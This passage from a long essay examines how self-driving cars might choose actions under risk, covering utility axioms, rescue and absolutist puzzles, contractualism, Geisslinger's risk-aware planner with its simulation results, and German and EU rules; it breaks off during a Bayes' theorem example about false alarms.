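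The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explained how to obtain the missing quantities in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their method starts from a person's preferences among gambles, including sure outcomes as a special case. Textbooks usually present their conditions as four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
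- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a 40% chance of A to a 40% chance of B when the remaining 60% leads to the same thing either way. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique once we pick a zero and a unit, much as a temperature scale is.

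Continuity lets us measure how bad Ada and Ben each think one death is compared with five. We ask each of them what chance of five deaths, with no deaths otherwise, would be exactly as bad as one certain death. On a scale from 0 for no deaths to 100 for five, Ada's answer of 20% puts one death at 20, and Ben's answer of 50% puts it at 50. We can get these numbers only by asking about a gamble. The axioms also don't determine which answer is correct, since Ada and Ben can both satisfy them.

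A more direct argument for Ada's numbers is that each of the five would lose as much as the one would, so five deaths are five times as bad. Many people will find this convincing, but it assumes that the losses are equal and that they can be added up. The verdict in the switch case, which Ben shares, does not establish either assumption. Even someone who agrees that five deaths are five times as bad need not conclude that a 30% chance of them is 1.5 times as bad as one certain death. They might be especially averse to large disasters, or they might reject the independence axiom because they think it matters how fairly the chances are shared out beforehand, as well as who is harmed in the end.

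We should therefore accept a narrower version of Keeling's reply. Cases with known outcomes can help show which features belong in the utility function and whether each one raises or lowers utility. To determine how much each feature counts, we need a separate argument or judgements about gambles.

### Acts that are best in no possible state

Even with the correct verdict for every fully specified case and accurate probabilities, a designer would not have enough to choose an action. An example that Donald Regan described in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), and that Derek Parfit later made well known, shows why.

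Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and each shaft is equally likely. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only one miner.

| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if they are in B | Expected deaths |
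|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Blocking neither shaft seems clearly right. Yet the rescuers know it is not the best action, because blocking whichever shaft the miners are in would save everyone.

Frank Jackson gave a medical version in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). A doctor is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which. She should prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

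These cases show that we can't apply trolley verdicts by finding the best action for each possible state of the world and then choosing the action most likely to be best. In Jackson's case, drugs B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best and A has no chance, so a doctor who followed this method would pick at random between B and C, one of which would cure the patient and the other kill. Similarly, a car that might be facing either a person or an empty bag should brake. Swerving would be best if it is a person and holding course would be best if it is a bag, but braking is only slightly worse than the best action in either state.

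"Only slightly worse" is again a matter of quantity. The verdict about the miners is robust, but even that depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Somebody who thought ten deaths were less than twice as bad as one would prefer to block a shaft and risk all ten miners dying.

This gives Nyholm and Smids some support, because compromises like drug A have no counterpart among choices with known outcomes, where there is no reason to hedge. A designer who had studied only trolley cases might never think of braking as a moral option in its own right. But a new kind of act does not by itself require a new kind of reasoning, since one rule, minimising expected harm, can explain both why the bystander turns the trolley and why the rescuers leave the shafts open.

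### Whether "ought" follows the facts or the evidence

Some philosophers, called *objectivists*, would deny that the doctor ought to prescribe drug A. They think that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. If B is the cure, they would say that the doctor ought to prescribe B and that choosing A is a mistake, though a sensible one for which nobody should blame her. Other philosophers think that what she ought to do depends on her evidence, which makes A the right choice.

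Thomson defended an objectivist view in *Imposing Risks* (1986) by appealing to advice. When someone asked her what they ought to do, she thought she had to find out what was actually the case, not study the person's beliefs. Similarly, if a colleague who had seen the laboratory results told the doctor that she ought to prescribe B, the colleague would seem to be answering the doctor's own question. Defenders of the evidence view can reply that the colleague has given the doctor new evidence, which changes what she ought to prescribe from A to B.

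The main difficulty for objectivists is that their "ought" is little help to someone who has to act. The doctor knows that, in their sense, she ought not to prescribe A, but if she is conscientious, she prescribes it anyway. Michael Zimmerman stressed this point in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), where he argued that obligations depend on the evidence available. It does seem odd that a careful person would rightly do what she knows she ought not to do.

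Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a related example about prudence. A man has to get from Egypt to South Africa, and a friend advises him to fly because he can reasonably expect flying to be much safer than going by boat. The plane crashes, while a colleague who took the boat has a pleasant journey. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that flying was still the prudent choice. An objectivist could agree and add that, given the facts, the man ought to have taken the boat.

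Parfit's solution in *On What Matters* (2011) was to distinguish several senses of "ought", including one relative to the facts and one relative to the evidence. This seems the most useful approach for cars, because the disagreement has little effect on what to install. Software cannot respond to facts it does not have, so an objectivist engineer who wants a sensible policy will presumably make the car brake for the uncertain shape. An engineer who thinks that "ought" depends on the evidence will do the same and only describe the policy differently. On the evidence view, the switch case is a case where the evidence settles every outcome, so it lies at one end of the same scale as the uncertain cases.

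The design depends on whose evidence counts. The manufacturer has crash records when it writes the policy, and the car has sensor readings at the scene. Nyholm and Smids suggest that different principles may suit different times. Minimising the expected number of deaths may be easier to justify as an aim for planners than as a standard for judging how a driver reacted in a sudden emergency.

### Absolute prohibitions

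Until now, killing someone has had a finite weight, such as ten times the badness of letting someone die. Many people think some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. They would say that Thomson's surgeon may not cut up the healthy visitor to save five patients, or even five thousand. Such a prohibition is easy to state when the outcomes are known. Under uncertainty, its defenders have to say how likely an act must be to kill an innocent person before it is wrong. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that there is no good answer.

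In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. The person with the gun does not know whether the skier intends to kill them or is innocent. Shooting him is a permissible defence of others if he intends to kill them, but the absolutist says that nobody may shoot him if he is innocent.

One option is to prohibit any act with *some* chance of killing an innocent person. That would make it wrong to shoot the skier even if he were almost certainly a murderer. It would also rule out driving, since no car can reduce the chance of killing someone to zero. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the strict principles she criticises "would rule out all action" if we extended them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk for others, and that we can regulate such conduct only by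 making trade-offs in which the numbers count. Strict priorities have a similar defect even when they don't rule out every action. Goodall describes a car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. It might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would have led to a much milder collision.

At the other extreme, the absolutist could prohibit only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person. Hardly any real act meets that condition, so the prohibition would almost never apply. The absolutist seems to need a threshold somewhere in between.

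Suppose the threshold is 5%. An act with a 4% chance of killing an innocent person is then permissible if the reason for doing it is good enough. If two such acts have independent risks, the chance that neither kills an innocent person is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. The chance that at least one does is therefore 7.84%, which is above the threshold even though each act's own risk is below it. Jackson and Smith make this point with two skiers on separate slopes. The absolutist would have to say that one may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both, even though shooting both consists only of shooting the first and shooting the second.

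A lower threshold does not help. If the limit were one in a million, a car with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone on each trip would pass when each trip was judged separately, but fail when eleven trips were judged as a single course of action.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch give what is probably the best reply on the absolutist's behalf in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argue that prohibitions of this kind protect individuals, so we should compare the threshold with the risk to each person, without combining risks to different people. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, and no one person faces the 7.84% risk. If both acts endangered the *same* person, that person could object to the combined risk. Criminal trials offer some support for this view. If juries convicted whenever they were 96% sure, a hundred independent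 convictions at that level would have a 98% chance of including at least one innocent person. Few people would conclude that the last jury should acquit because of the earlier convictions.

The drawback of this reply is that it permits a great deal of killing, provided the risk is spread thinly. A company could expose a million people to a tiny risk each, expect several of them to die, and stay well below the limit for any one person. Some will think we already accept this from ordinary traffic, while others will think a prohibition on killing should take into account how many people a company expects to kill.

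Another reply is to apply the threshold to whole plans. That suits designers, who choose policies, but it makes permissibility depend on how we group the acts. A manufacturer that doubled its fleet might exceed the threshold without any of its cars driving differently. If someone has already carried out the first risky act and found that it harmed nobody, the second carries only a 4% risk, and it is unclear why the first should still count against it.

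The absolutist can also give up the threshold and return to finite weights. If killing an innocent person has a weight of 10, a 4% chance of it has a weight of 0.4. Suppose each act carries that risk and has a benefit of 0.5, which justifies it. Together the two acts have an expected harm of 0.8 and a benefit of 1, so both remain justified and the puzzle disappears. This version fits Keeling's model and is by far the easiest to program. But the prohibition is no longer absolute, because a large enough benefit would justify even a certain killing. Most designers will probably have to accept this for ordinary driving decisions. They could still cap the risk to any one person, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's argument would allow.

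### The statistical trolley

Considering many trips together might seem to bring certainty back. In 2019, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan wrote *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* for engineers who think that ethics requires only avoiding crashes. They argued that a car that only tries to avoid casualties has no way to choose when every path is likely to cause some. They also argued that the choice arises even without such an emergency, because small risks add up to near-certain totals over millions of trips. Shariff called this the statistical trolley problem. The bull bar in the title is a rigid frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Nobody can say which pedestrian a particular bull bar will injure, but regulators can compare the number of injuries with and without bull bars.

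The arithmetic is sound as long as the crashes are independent and their probability is known. In Krügel's cycle lane example, a billion passes led to 100 extra collisions on average, and the actual number would fall between about 80 and 120 roughly 95% of the time. The manufacturer is then choosing between two fairly predictable totals, much as Thomson's bystander chooses between two tracks.

Ben's position is also harder to defend when the choice is repeated many times. Suppose a fleet faces his choice 1,000 times, with independent risks. A policy of always accepting the one certain death leads to 1,000 deaths. A policy of always taking the 30% chance leads to about 1,500, and almost certainly to more than 1,300. If Ben cares about the total number of deaths, he should now side with Ada, although he would have taken the gamble in any single crash. But he may care instead about the number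 of fatal crashes, which is 1,000 under the first policy and only about 300 under the second. Because the totals are predictable at this scale, Ada and Ben no longer disagree about whether to gamble, but they still have to decide whether to count deaths or fatal crashes.

The totals are for a whole policy, so copying a trolley verdict into the software for a similar scene can be misleading. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on many scenes with unavoidable crashes. The other objects that this could make the car drive worse the rest of the time, or end up in such scenes more often. If the second programmer is right, the best policy might produce a car that, in a few rare cases, hits five people instead of one. Both programmers could accept that result because they accept the principle that the switch case seemed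 to support.

A manufacturer may be able to predict how many people will die under a policy without knowing who they will be. The person on Thomson's side track will die if the bystander throws the switch, and so has good reason to object. When a manufacturer chooses a lane position, no particular cyclist is certain to die. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that introducing self-driving cars therefore differs from a standard trolley case. Whether a safety feature is in someone's interest depends on how it affects their chances at the time of the decision, not on whether they later have an accident. A policy might improve everyone's chances and still lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived. A policy might also reduce total deaths by shifting most of the risk to cyclists, and the total would not show this.

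Knowing that cars will make many passes also doesn't tell engineers the probability of a collision. Over a billion passes, the number of collisions will be close to a billion times the true probability. If engineers cannot tell whether the added risk is one in ten million or five in ten million, they cannot tell whether to expect 100 collisions or 500. The count will eventually show which estimate is right, but only after the collisions they wanted to predict have happened.

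Independence is also doubtful, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cause 10,000 extra collisions before anyone could correct it, and otherwise causes none. The expected number of extra collisions is 100, as in the cycle-lane example, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. People who agree on how to judge every known total can still disagree about whether the manufacturer should release the update.

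## Choosing a rule for imposing risk on people

Once a designer has estimated the probabilities and severities, the car still needs a rule for choosing an action based on them, and the main rules can lead to different actions in the same situation. Suppose a self-driving car has two options. Option A gives one pedestrian a 3% risk of death. Option B gives the four occupants of another car a 1% risk of a crash that kills them all. Every collision is fatal, and nobody else is in danger.

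In the table, pᵢ is the probability that person i suffers harm and sᵢ is the severity of that harm, with a death counting as 1. The fifth row uses an invented limit of 2%. In the sixth, the pedestrian is assumed to bear half the responsibility for the danger, so rᵢ is 0.5 for the pedestrian and 0 for everyone else.

| Rule | Formula | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least collision probability | Minimise the probability of a collision | 3% | 1% | B |
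| Least expected harm | Minimise the sum of pᵢ × sᵢ | 0.03 | 0.04 | A |
| Smallest maximum individual risk | Minimise the largest pᵢ | 3% | 1% | B |
| Equal risk | Minimise the average gap between two people's risks | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | B |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Allow an option only if every pᵢ is at most 2% | Fails | Passes | B |
| Greater risk for those who created the danger | Minimise the sum of (1 − rᵢ) × pᵢ × sᵢ | 0.015 | 0.04 | A |
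| Maximin | Minimise the harm in the worst possible outcome | 1 death | 4 deaths | A |

Options A and B are close in expected deaths. B would have fewer if the probability of its crash were below 0.75%. The comparison of individual risks would reverse only if that probability rose above 3%. Between those figures, a designer has to decide whether expected deaths or individual risk matters more.

### Collisions, deaths and individual risks

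The rule of least collision probability needs the least information, because the designer never has to specify how bad any collision would be. This is also its flaw, because a car following the rule would accept a 1.9% chance of killing a cyclist to avoid a 2% chance of scraping a parked van. The public does not seem to want this rule, since people's preferences in a survey that Krügel reports differed significantly from mere collision avoidance.

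A simple argument for least expected harm is that it leads to fewer deaths over many cases. If a fleet faced this choice 1,000 times, with independent risks, option A would lead to about 30 deaths and option B to about 40. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave another argument, based on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 0.6% risk of dying under A and a 0.8% risk under B, so they would choose A out of self-interest alone.

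But the pedestrian isn't behind any such veil, and may ask why they should bear the whole risk. Sven Ove Hansson makes this point with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% risk of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% risk of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

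The rule of smallest maximum individual risk captures that thought. It compares people one at a time, so the pedestrian, at 3%, has a stronger objection than any single occupant, at 1%. But the number of people at risk makes no difference under this rule. A car following it would spare one pedestrian a 3% risk by giving each of 40 bus passengers a 2.9% risk, raising the expected deaths from 0.03 to 1.16. In Hansson's factory, the rule would require releasing the gas. I suspect many people who sympathise with the repairman would hesitate at ten expected deaths, which suggests that neither rule is adequate alone.

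### Equality, limits and responsibility

A designer concerned with fairness could also equalise risks. Under option A, the pedestrian's risk is three percentage points higher than each occupant's, so the average difference across the ten possible pairs of the five people in the example is 1.2 points. Equalising risks would stop a manufacturer from repeatedly lowering the total risk by moving danger onto the same group, such as cyclists.

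The drawback is that a car can equalise risks by making somebody worse off. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) gives an extreme case in which one option is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm. The other option gives one of them a 10% chance of a harm a tenth as bad and leaves the other safe. The first option is perfectly equal but worse for both people.

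A limit on acceptable risk avoids this problem, because under such a limit no one's risk can be too low. Regulators can also publish the limit and check that vehicles stay within it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) points out that societies already set such limits implicitly. A speed limit, for instance, reflects how much danger the authorities will accept in exchange for faster traffic.

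However, a limit alone rarely decides between options. In the example, both options would pass a limit of 5% and neither would pass a limit of 0.5%, so the designer would need a second rule in either case. A very low limit can also leave a robot unable to move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

The case for putting more risk on those who created the danger rests on fairness and incentives. Someone who obeys the traffic rules can fairly complain if a car endangers them to protect someone who broke them. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop.

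Responsibility is hard to assess from the road, though. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the street may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker. Passengers complicate matters further. Suppose that the pedestrian did nothing wrong and that the driver of the other car is half responsible because of speeding. Discounting only the driver's risk gives option B a score of 0.035, still worse than A's 0.03. If the software discounted the risk to everyone in the car, B would score 0.02 and the self-driving car would choose it, putting three passengers in danger because their driver was speeding.

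### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these rules except maximin use probabilities, which the designer does not have under ambiguity. Under *maximin*, the best-known precautionary alternative, the designer chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls defended it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for choices in which the chooser has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with intolerable outcomes. He did not recommend it as a general rule for uncertain choices.

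Harsanyi's 1975 reply shows why with the example of someone who can take a dull job in New York or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should take the dull job, however safe flying is.

The dark shape that might be a person or an empty bag raises the same difficulty. If we apply maximin to the expected deaths in each case, the car should swerve towards the cyclist, imposing a 5% risk of death on them, even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the shape was a person. If we instead apply maximin to what could actually happen, the rule may not distinguish between braking and swerving, because somebody might die either way.

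A less extreme form of precaution, set out by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, uses a range of probabilities. The chooser considers every probability that seems credible, finds the worst expected result for each action, and takes the action whose worst expected result is least bad. If the chance that a person is there is between 0.1 and 0.3, the worst expected deaths are 0.27 for holding course, 0.04 for braking and 0.05 for swerving, so the car should brake. This seems to me the best precautionary rule for cars, but the designer still has to defend the ends of the range, because raising the upper end from 0.3 to 0.5 would make swerving the better option.

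### Justifying a risk to each person exposed

Several of these rules depend on whether people could reasonably object to a risk. *Contractualism* makes reasonable objection the test of right and wrong. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time and does not add them up. When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists have to decide whether an objection depends on a person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or on the harm someone eventually suffers (the *ex post* view).

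Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless a health authority produces one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if the authority chooses the second vaccine, but Frick thinks this choice is permissible because, beforehand, it is in every child's interest.

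On the ex post view, the authority should choose the first vaccine. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person's objection has its full weight even though we don't yet know who it will be. A child who would die has a far stronger objection than one who would be left with a limp. But the same reasoning seems to prohibit ordinary driving, since we know that traffic will kill somebody and no individual's convenience is as important as a life. The ex ante view can permit driving, because each person accepts a small risk and gains a great deal of mobility.

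Frick's critics focus on how much the ex ante view depends on not knowing who will die. Suppose a third vaccine would leave 999,000 children healthy but could not work for 1,000 children whom the authority can already name. Those children face certain death, so each has a decisive objection. The death toll is the same as the expected toll of the second vaccine, yet the ex ante view permits the second vaccine but forbids the third.

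Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013) explains why this is awkward. Their argument implies that the authority should reject the second vaccine now, because it knows it would do so if it learned which children would die, whichever children they are. The reasoning is more secure here than it was for the trapped miners, because with full information the authority would choose the same vaccine in every case.

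An ex ante contractualist can answer that learning the names changes what the authority can justify, because a particular child then loses everything for the sake of others. I find this reasonable, but it makes the timing of the assessment very important.

In another of Frick's cases, the authority could draw lots to choose some children, then perform lethal experiments on them to find a cure for the rest. Before the draw, the plan would improve every child's prospects, yet it is plainly wrong. Frick divides a plan into stages and requires that each stage be justifiable to each person when it happens. The plan fails this test because, after the draw, nobody can justify the experiments to the children who lost.

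This matters for cars because a manufacturer may defend its policy by saying that it lowered everyone's risk when adopted. Under Frick's test, that may not be enough, because the company must also be able to justify the car's choice when it detects a particular pedestrian and selects a path that will probably kill them. In our example, option A might lower everyone's risk when averaged over a lifetime in which people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers. At the scene, however, the relevant comparison is between a 3% risk for the pedestrian and a 1% risk for each occupant, which favours option B.

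In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that other considerations can override this right. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Two motorists, for example, endanger each other, but both benefit from a system that lets them drive.

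A benefit to other people is therefore not enough to justify imposing a risk on someone. For example, if a woman lives beside a busy road and never rides in a self-driving taxi, the operator cannot justify her risk by citing its passengers' shorter journeys. It could say that its taxis are less likely to hit her than the human drivers they replace, provided that this is true on her street as well as on average. Hansson's condition strictly limits what counts as a justification, but it is too general to determine the choice between options A and B.

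### From rules to software

Google's patent *Consideration of Risks in Active Sensing for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2014) describes an early way of programming expected utility. The earlier table about a car stuck behind a truck comes from this patent. For each movement that could improve the car's view, the software adds up the penalties and compares the total with the expected value of the extra information.

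The four penalties listed earlier add up to 7. If they were the only ones, the car would move for a view worth 10 and stay put for a view worth 5. The sizes of the penalties reflect moral judgements, with hitting a pedestrian counting five times as much as being hit by an oncoming vehicle. The sum does not account for how the risk is spread among people. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, later took over the patent. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, not necessarily what its cars do.

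Geisslinger and colleagues went further with a planner they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It generates many paths and estimates the risk each one creates for each road user. That risk is the highest expected harm from a collision at any moment along the path.

The team rated harm from 0 to 1, based on the probability of serious injury in US crash records. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a road user's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of about 47 km/h for the pedestrian and less than 3 km/h for the car. The model treats people without a vehicle around them as more vulnerable, but does not use age or sex.

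The planner first discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, if any others are available. It then compares the rest by a cost that includes comfort, progress and the following measure of risk:

risk cost = w₁ × T + w₂ × E + w₃ × M − w₁ × R

- T is the average risk of all the road users, so lowering it lowers the total risk.
- E is the average difference between two risks.
- M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power of at least 1.
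- R is the average of each road user's risk multiplied by their responsibility, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

The *w*s are weights. Because T and R have the same weight, the formula discounts the risk of a responsible person, so someone with a responsibility of 0.3 has 70% of their risk counted in the total. If every available path exceeds the risk limit, the planner minimises only the risk cost, ignoring comfort and progress.

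The weights can determine which option has the lower cost. Suppose the planner counted all five people in options A and B separately. M, the greatest harm, would be the same for both options, since each could kill someone. With equal weights, B would have the lower cost. With the weights that Geisslinger later took from an online survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest harm), A's cost would be about 2% lower than B's.

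In practice, the planner would choose B with either set of weights, because it gives each vehicle one risk value and has no data on how many people are inside. Its "total risk" therefore adds up risk across road users and can differ considerably from expected deaths.

The equality term can also lower the risk cost when a change benefits nobody. If the safest road user's risk goes up and nobody else's changes, E falls by twice as much as T rises, so with equal weights the risk cost goes down. The survey weights prevent this when nobody is responsible for the danger, but not when the safest road user has a responsibility above about 0.55. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their design never seeks to increase a responsible person's risk without a benefit, but the formula does not guarantee this.

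### The planner in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the equal-weight planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with a planner that had no risk term. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the equal-weight planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed other road users to considerably less. The harm to others in simulated crashes was similar under these two planners.

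Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and also ran each rule separately. The table shows the total harm from the crashes, with each injury scored on the same scale of 0 to 1. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimised | Own car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
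|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one more than halved harm to vulnerable road users but barely changed total harm. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car. But harm to the car rose by 0.51 and harm to other vehicles rose by 1.07, so the occupants of other vehicles bore most of the added harm.

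The greatest-harm rule did almost as badly as a planner with no risk term, which is roughly what one would expect from a rule that ignores probability. Compared with minimising total risk alone, the combined planner did only slightly better for vulnerable road users and slightly worse overall. Both differences are smaller than the harm from one very severe crash, so they are weak evidence for either design.

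The risk limit made a larger difference. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the limit to one in a million raised harm to 12.73. The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and would not brake for the car, so a very cautious car could cause crashes by slowing down or stopping. Some of the improvement may be due to the planner ignoring comfort and progress whenever it cannot meet the limit.

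Fixed traffic also meant the team could not test the responsibility term. The scenarios' creators had deliberately made many of them dangerous, and the only uncertainty was where other road users would go. The results are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting injuries on real roads.

### The dispute over combining principles

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo criticised the planner. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the two argue that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that those principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

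Maximin is an example of the first problem. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute it to Rawls, who used it to choose the basic institutions of a society when people cannot rely on probabilities. But their planner has estimated the probabilities and just doesn't use them in the maximin term. Rawls was also concerned with how well off people are over their whole lives, and the person who would suffer most in a collision may otherwise be very well off.

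The second problem is less damaging in itself, because people often have to balance principles that conflict. Geisslinger defends combining them on the grounds that any one alone would sometimes give an unacceptable answer. Minimising total risk, for instance, could mean exposing one person to a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to avoid exposing two people to a 50% chance each of a harm 60% as bad. He presents the planner as an engineer's first proposal that improves on existing software, not as a complete ethical theory.

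That is a fair defence of using several considerations, but it does not justify adding them together in this way. A weighted sum always produces an answer, even if nobody can explain why one unit of inequality is worth a given amount of total risk. The trade-offs are even harder to explain because the greatest-harm term raises harm to a power, which Geisslinger chose to bring harms into the same range as the much smaller risks. With a power of 1, a harm of 0.5 contributes 0.5 before weighting, but with a power of 10, it contributes about 0.001. The choice of power can therefore matter more than the weights people chose in the survey.

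Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risks only from the car's own perspective, so it ignores what other road users can see and predict.

Other engineers have nevertheless adopted parts of the design. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used a similar risk cost to train a car by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions. The software is trained to earn the highest reward for ordinary driving while keeping the expected total risk cost within a limit. If the total exceeds the limit, the penalty for risk increases.

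This budget covers a whole course of driving, so a policy could allow a large risk at one moment and stay within the budget by keeping risk low at other times. A limit on each manoeuvre would not allow that. Li and Okhrin report that their method produced lower risk than the methods they compared it with, in tests on recorded traffic. They predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by adding random errors to the paths they actually took, which is easier than predicting those movements from a car's sensor data.

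### German and European requirements

German law rules out some of these designs but leaves the choice among the rest open. The ethics commission's 2017 guidelines, which Bonnefon and colleagues quote, informed this law. The guidelines allow authorities to license automated driving only if it is expected to reduce harm. This condition is weaker than Hansson's because it concerns total harm, which can fall even as some people face more danger than before.

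The Autonomous Driving Act followed in 2021 and requires a system that avoids and reduces harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The car must also bring itself to a safe stop if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines which aspects of such dilemmas the act regulates and which it does not. The choice between Options A and B is unregulated, because both endanger human life, neither depends on personal characteristics, and the act does not specify whether a 3% risk to one person is worse than a 1% risk to four.

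Geisslinger explains that the ethics commission rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others, because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. Software that minimises casualties may still be lawful, but the constitution may also require it to reduce every road user's risk to the same extent, before anyone knows who the victims will be. This condition is close to ex ante contractualism.

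Geisslinger says that his planner meets this condition, but his results do not clearly support the claim. The combined planner reduced harm for every group compared with the planner that had no risk term, by 23% for the car, 51% for other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users. But two of the three groups were worse off under the combined planner than under the selfish one.

The European Commission's expert group published 20 non-binding recommendations in 2020. It treated dilemmas as extreme cases of ordinary risk management and called for shared ethical principles to govern how cars distribute risk. It also recommended that cars help redress inequalities in vulnerability between road users. This recommendation gives some support to option B, which protects the person without a vehicle, but the group did not prescribe a formula.

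Binding European rules for approving fully automated vehicles, issued in August 2022, forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics, as the German act does. They also forbid giving people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside, which seems to exclude the selfish planner. The rules set an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for the system as a whole. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would reach ten million hours in 100 days. The limit covers all deaths together, so a manufacturer could meet it even if almost everyone its cars killed was a pedestrian.

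## Guarding against errors in human reasoning about probability

Every rule for imposing risk except maximin needs probabilities, and people have to interpret them. Engineers choose weights and thresholds, regulators set limits, and survey respondents say which risks they would accept. Psychologists have found that people misjudge probabilities in fairly regular ways, and some of these mistakes can change which action looks best. Other departures from the standard theory of choice may express people's values, and a designer who treated every departure as an error would overrule the people the car puts at risk.

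### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose a detector watches for people in the road. It raises an alarm in 99% of scenes that contain a person and a false alarm in 1% of scenes that don't. One scene in 1,000 contains a person.

It is tempting to think that an alarm is 99% likely to be right. But 100,000 scenes would include only 100 with a person, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 scenes. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be true, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

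P(person | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

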